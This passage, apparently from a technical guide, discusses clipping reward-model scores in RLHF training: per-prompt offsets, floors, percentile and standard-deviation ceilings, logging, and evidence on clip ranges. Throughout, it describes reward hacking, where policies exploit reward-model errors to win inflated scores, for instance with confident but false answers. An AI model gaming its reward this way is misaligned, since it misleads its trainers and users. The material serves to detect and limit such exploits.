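The reward model's zero point can differ between prompts, so the same ceiling can be too low for one prompt and too high for another. Suppose three ordinary responses to prompt A score 6, 7 and 8, three to prompt B score −3, −1 and 0, and an exploit on either prompt scores 20. The table compares a ceiling of 5 on the score with a ceiling of 2 on the score minus that of a reference response to the same prompt. The reference scores are 7 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B.

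| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | 6, 7, 8 | −3, −1, 0 |
| Gap between best and worst, no ceiling | 2 | 3 |
| Gap with a ceiling of 5 on the score | 0 | 3 |
| Exploit's lead over the best ordinary response, same ceiling | 0 | 5 |
| Gap with a ceiling of 2 on the lead | 2 | 3 |
| Exploit's lead over the best ordinary response, same ceiling | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling of 5 makes prompt A useless for training and leaves the exploit on prompt B 5 points ahead. Lowering the ceiling would reduce the exploit's lead but would not help prompt A, and raising it enough to make prompt A useful would increase the exploit's reward. If the offset varies by topic, so will the harm from clipping. For example, a model might get no training signal on cooking questions because the reward model scores all cooking answers highly.

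Measuring the lead over a reference response solves most of this, since an offset that affects both responses cancels out. It requires at least one extra response per prompt, which the reference model has to write and the reward model has to score. Fu and colleagues averaged over ten reference responses by default, but found that one was enough for good performance. They also compared several S-shaped reward functions with and without this centering, and the centered versions had consistently higher win rates. Their explanation is that a policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its centered scores begin near zero, where these functions are steepest. Uncentered scores may begin on a flat part, where better answers get almost no extra reward, and with a hard clip range in the wrong place they would get none.

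### What a floor hides

With a floor of −5, a clumsy answer that scores −6 and a dangerous one that scores −40 receive the same reward. As in games, where clipping shrinks large losses, this can favor a style of answering that usually scores well but occasionally produces a very bad answer.

A reward model may contain little of this information in the first place. The preference loss is almost zero once the better response leads by 5 points, so training hardly pushes the score of a disastrous answer any lower. The data often don't record how much better one response is, either. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, but then dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. In the reward models that Huang and colleagues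 trained, the lowest validation scores averaged between −3.0 and −5.5, depending on model size, so a floor of −5 would rarely have changed a score.

A ceiling without a floor is therefore the more cautious choice for reward model scores, because it keeps any penalty the reward model gives bad answers. Researchers also use ceilings alone on process rewards, which score each step of a solution separately. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says such a ceiling keeps models from collecting reward by repeating themselves or dragging out a solution. This can work only if the ceiling is low enough. With a ceiling of 0.5 per step, ten filler steps can still add 5 points. With a ceiling of 0, they add nothing, but every imperfect step lowers the total, so the model may start to skip steps it needs.

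Clipping a reward only from below makes sense when it has an upper limit but no lower one. *LongR* (2026) trains language models to reason over long texts, using a reward that contains a ratio. The reward normally can't exceed 1 but can fall without limit. The paper compares versions with and without a floor of −1 on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding the floor raised the score on LongBench v2, a long-document benchmark, from 36.23 to 36.98, with gains of 0.56 to 1.04 points on all five subsets. This is one comparison with an overall gain of less than a point, so it is better evidence that the floor did no harm than that it helped.

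### Excellent answer or exploit?

If a response scores 12 where most score 4, it could be an excellent answer or it could exploit an error in the reward model. Clipping treats both the same way. A ceiling low enough to remove the extra reward for exploits also removes it for excellent answers, unless all the exploits score far above every legitimate answer, and many don't.

One of Bai and colleagues' test cases suggests that clipping can't always separate deserved high scores from undeserved ones. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. The other answer is fluent and detailed but gets the number of electors wrong. The reward models scored the second much higher. A correct answer in the same style would presumably score about as high, so no ceiling could remove the reward for the wrong answer and keep it for the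 right one. People wrote this example by hand, and Bai and colleagues caution that it probably differs from the model-written text the reward models were trained on. But Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in the test pairs where their reward models' scores differed most from human preferences. The English model gave low scores to answers in which the assistant admitted lacking information and high scores to confident answers with false claims.

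How well high reward scores predict human preference depends heavily on where the responses come from. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had three people rate each answer to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale, and found its reward models well calibrated overall. However, Meta plotted the average score at each human rating, while choosing a ceiling for clipping depends on the average rating at each score. Good answers can score high on average even if a few bad answers score higher still, and training will push the model toward those few.

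Bai and colleagues checked whether the gap between two scores predicted which response people chose. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the prediction was very accurate. It became less useful at the top. When they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They gave three reasons:

- Telling two sophisticated answers apart takes more ability.
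- The training data contain few very good answers.
- Two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores.

The third reason doesn't imply a fault in the reward model. If two answers' scores differ by 0.3, even a perfectly calibrated model should pick the preferred answer only 57% of the time. Lower accuracy among high-scoring answers therefore doesn't prove that high scores are inflated. It does mean that small differences between high scores carry little information, so clipping them loses little.

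They also limited their claim of calibration to scores within the range they had tested, and reported serious failures when reinforcement learning pushed scores much higher. Fu and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in their runs. A calibration test on ordinary responses can't show where to set a ceiling, because training changes which responses get the highest scores. The test has to use judgments of responses from the model being trained.

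### Ways to set the range

A developer can set the range as a **multiple of the scores' standard deviation**, which is easy to compute and adapts to any reward model's scale. If scores are normally distributed, a range of one standard deviation either side of the mean clips 32% of them, two clip 5%, three clip 0.3%, and five clip fewer than one in a million. The rule clips about the same share whether the extreme responses are good or bad. If the mean and standard deviation keep updating, the range also rises with the scores. A developer can avoid that by measuring both once, on the reference model's responses, and keeping the limits fixed.

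Zheng and colleagues advised developers to clip loosely partly because a limited number of trials couldn't show them which width was best.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) offers some theoretical guidance on what share of values to clip, though it analyzes a related operation, clipping the log-probability ratios that make up the KL estimate. Clipping reduces random noise but adds a bias. Because more samples reduce the noise but not the bias, the paper recommends choosing the threshold by the share of values it clips, and clipping a smaller share as the number of samples grows.

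The same trade-off applies to scores. If scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a ceiling of 5 lowers their average by about 0.17, however many responses there are. The random error in the average is 0.5 with 16 responses, so the bias hardly matters, but with 1,600 responses the error is 0.05 and the bias is more than three times as large. But this reasoning treats extreme values as noise. An exploit scores high every time, so a larger sample doesn't average it out, and the rule can't be used to decide how tightly to clip against exploits.

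The developer can also score a set of responses from the reference model and set the limit at a percentile of those scores, such as the 85th or 99th. This ties the limit to text that the reward model probably scores accurately, and setting a separate limit for each prompt also removes the offset in scores between prompts. The method requires extra responses, and estimating a 99th percentile takes several hundred of them. A low percentile also limits how much the model can improve. With a hard limit at the 85th percentile, the reference model already gets the maximum reward on about one response in seven, and better responses get no additional reward.

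Fu and colleagues tested a soft version of clipping, taken from earlier work, in which the reward starts to flatten around the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the reference scores. After one epoch, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 47.6%. This was far better than plain PPO, which collapsed, but the model was still slightly worse than before training.

A developer can set the ceiling at **the score where judged quality starts to fall**. This is the most direct method, since it measures the decline that the ceiling is supposed to prevent. In one study, quality started to fall near an average score of 6. The developer has to continue a training run past that point, save checkpoints along the way, and have each one judged. With 200 comparisons per checkpoint, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a small decline is hard to detect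 and the turning point is uncertain.

The average score at the turning point also isn't a suitable limit for individual responses. If the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, about one response in six scores above 8, and those may be the only bad ones. A more informative method would be to sort the responses by score, have people compare an equal number from each band with reference responses, and set the ceiling where the win rate stops rising.

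How often people agree with each other gives a rough check on any limit. A 5-point lead implies that 99.3% of people will prefer the response. Yet Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and Fu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 78%. Near-unanimous preference is believable when one response is plainly bad, but when the reference response is decent, a 5-point lead more likely means that the reward model is overconfident.

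The range can be copied from someone else's code or from an earlier reward model. This takes no work at first, but it is probably the most common way to end up with a bad range. The 2.8-billion-parameter reward models that Huang and colleagues trained differed only in random seed, yet their mean scores varied widely. A model one standard deviation below the average would have a mean score of about −1.5, and one a standard deviation above it would have a mean of about 3.3. A ceiling of 5 would clip about one score in a million from the first model and 11% from the second.

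Shifting the scores so that human-written references average 0 resets the zero point after each retraining, but it doesn't correct a change in spread. The problem grows when the reward model is retrained more often. Bai and colleagues updated their models about weekly for five weeks, partly so that the reward model would keep up with new kinds of responses. Weekly updates are a good way to make high scores more trustworthy, but anyone who also uses a fixed clip range has to check the range every week.

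### What to record

The most important thing to log is the distribution of raw scores before clipping. Once most responses reach a ceiling of 5, the average clipped score stays near 5 whether the raw scores average 6 or 15. Someone who sees only the clipped reward can't distinguish a stable model from one that is still drifting.

The second is the share of responses that hit each limit, broken down by type of prompt. If half of the prompts behave like prompt A above and half like prompt B, the overall share is 50%, which hides that half of the prompts have no signal left. A share that rises steadily toward 100% means the reward has stopped guiding the model. Fu and colleagues stopped training when the bounded reward levelled off, and in their experiments the win rate was still high at that point. This method is sensible and takes little effort, but the reward would also level off if the model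 had reached the bound through exploits, so the method needs support from judgments.

Those judgments should use prompts held out from training and compare the current model with the reference model. They don't have to be expensive. Fu and colleagues had two members of their team and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judge 200 comparisons. The trained model won 70.0% and 71.5% of them according to the two people and 68.5% according to GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano agreed with each person about 75% of the time, almost as often as the two people agreed with each other. However, the trained model used the sigmoid rule, and a model judge may do worse on the strange text that an unbounded run produces.

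Zheng and colleagues recommend three further measures that need no judge: the KL divergence from the reference model, the length of responses, and perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to its own text. All three changed sharply in their collapsed runs.

### The case against clipping

Clipping introduces a bias that no amount of data removes, and above the ceiling or below the floor, better answers get no extra reward. The clipping range also has to be tuned, and its best value changes with the reward model. Some models may not need clipping. In the newest experiments by Fu and colleagues, plain PPO, with no bound on the reward, collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but improved gradually on Qwen3-4B-Base.

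*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides evidence that the clip range matters little. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school math problems, using rewards from a second model that learned by comparing the Llama model's solutions with expert ones. They tried six clip ranges and kept everything else fixed.

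| Clip range | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| No clipping | 58% |

They concluded that clipping was "a secondary design choice". The table shows no trend, and the widest range did worst even though it should behave almost like no clipping. The 6-point gap between the widest range and no clipping is probably variation between training runs, and if so, the test could not have detected a moderate effect of clipping. The setup also had other protection, including a KL penalty and rewards standardized within each group of responses. They kept updating the reward model during training, so an exploit could lose its value, a correction that a frozen reward model lacks.

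Zheng and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues for a common belief that reward clipping is ineffective or even harmful in traditional reinforcement learning, but the cited study didn't isolate the effect of clipping.

A loose range avoids almost all the drawbacks of clipping. Suppose typical scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model returns 500 for one malformed response in a batch of 64. Whitening the advantages would divide them by about 62 instead of 2, and the other 63 responses would barely affect the update. Clipping scores to between −10 and 10 prevents this and would change fewer than one in a million typical scores. This range needs no careful tuning and adds negligible bias.

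A loose range doesn't prevent overoptimization, since it leaves nearly every exploit its full reward. It doesn't catch every numerical fault either. *LongR* notes that its floor does nothing about a ratio with a zero denominator, so code still has to check for undefined values separately. But a loose range is useful for monitoring. The number of responses that reach its limits should stay close to zero, and if that number rises, either the reward model's scale has changed or the language model has found text that scores abnormally high.
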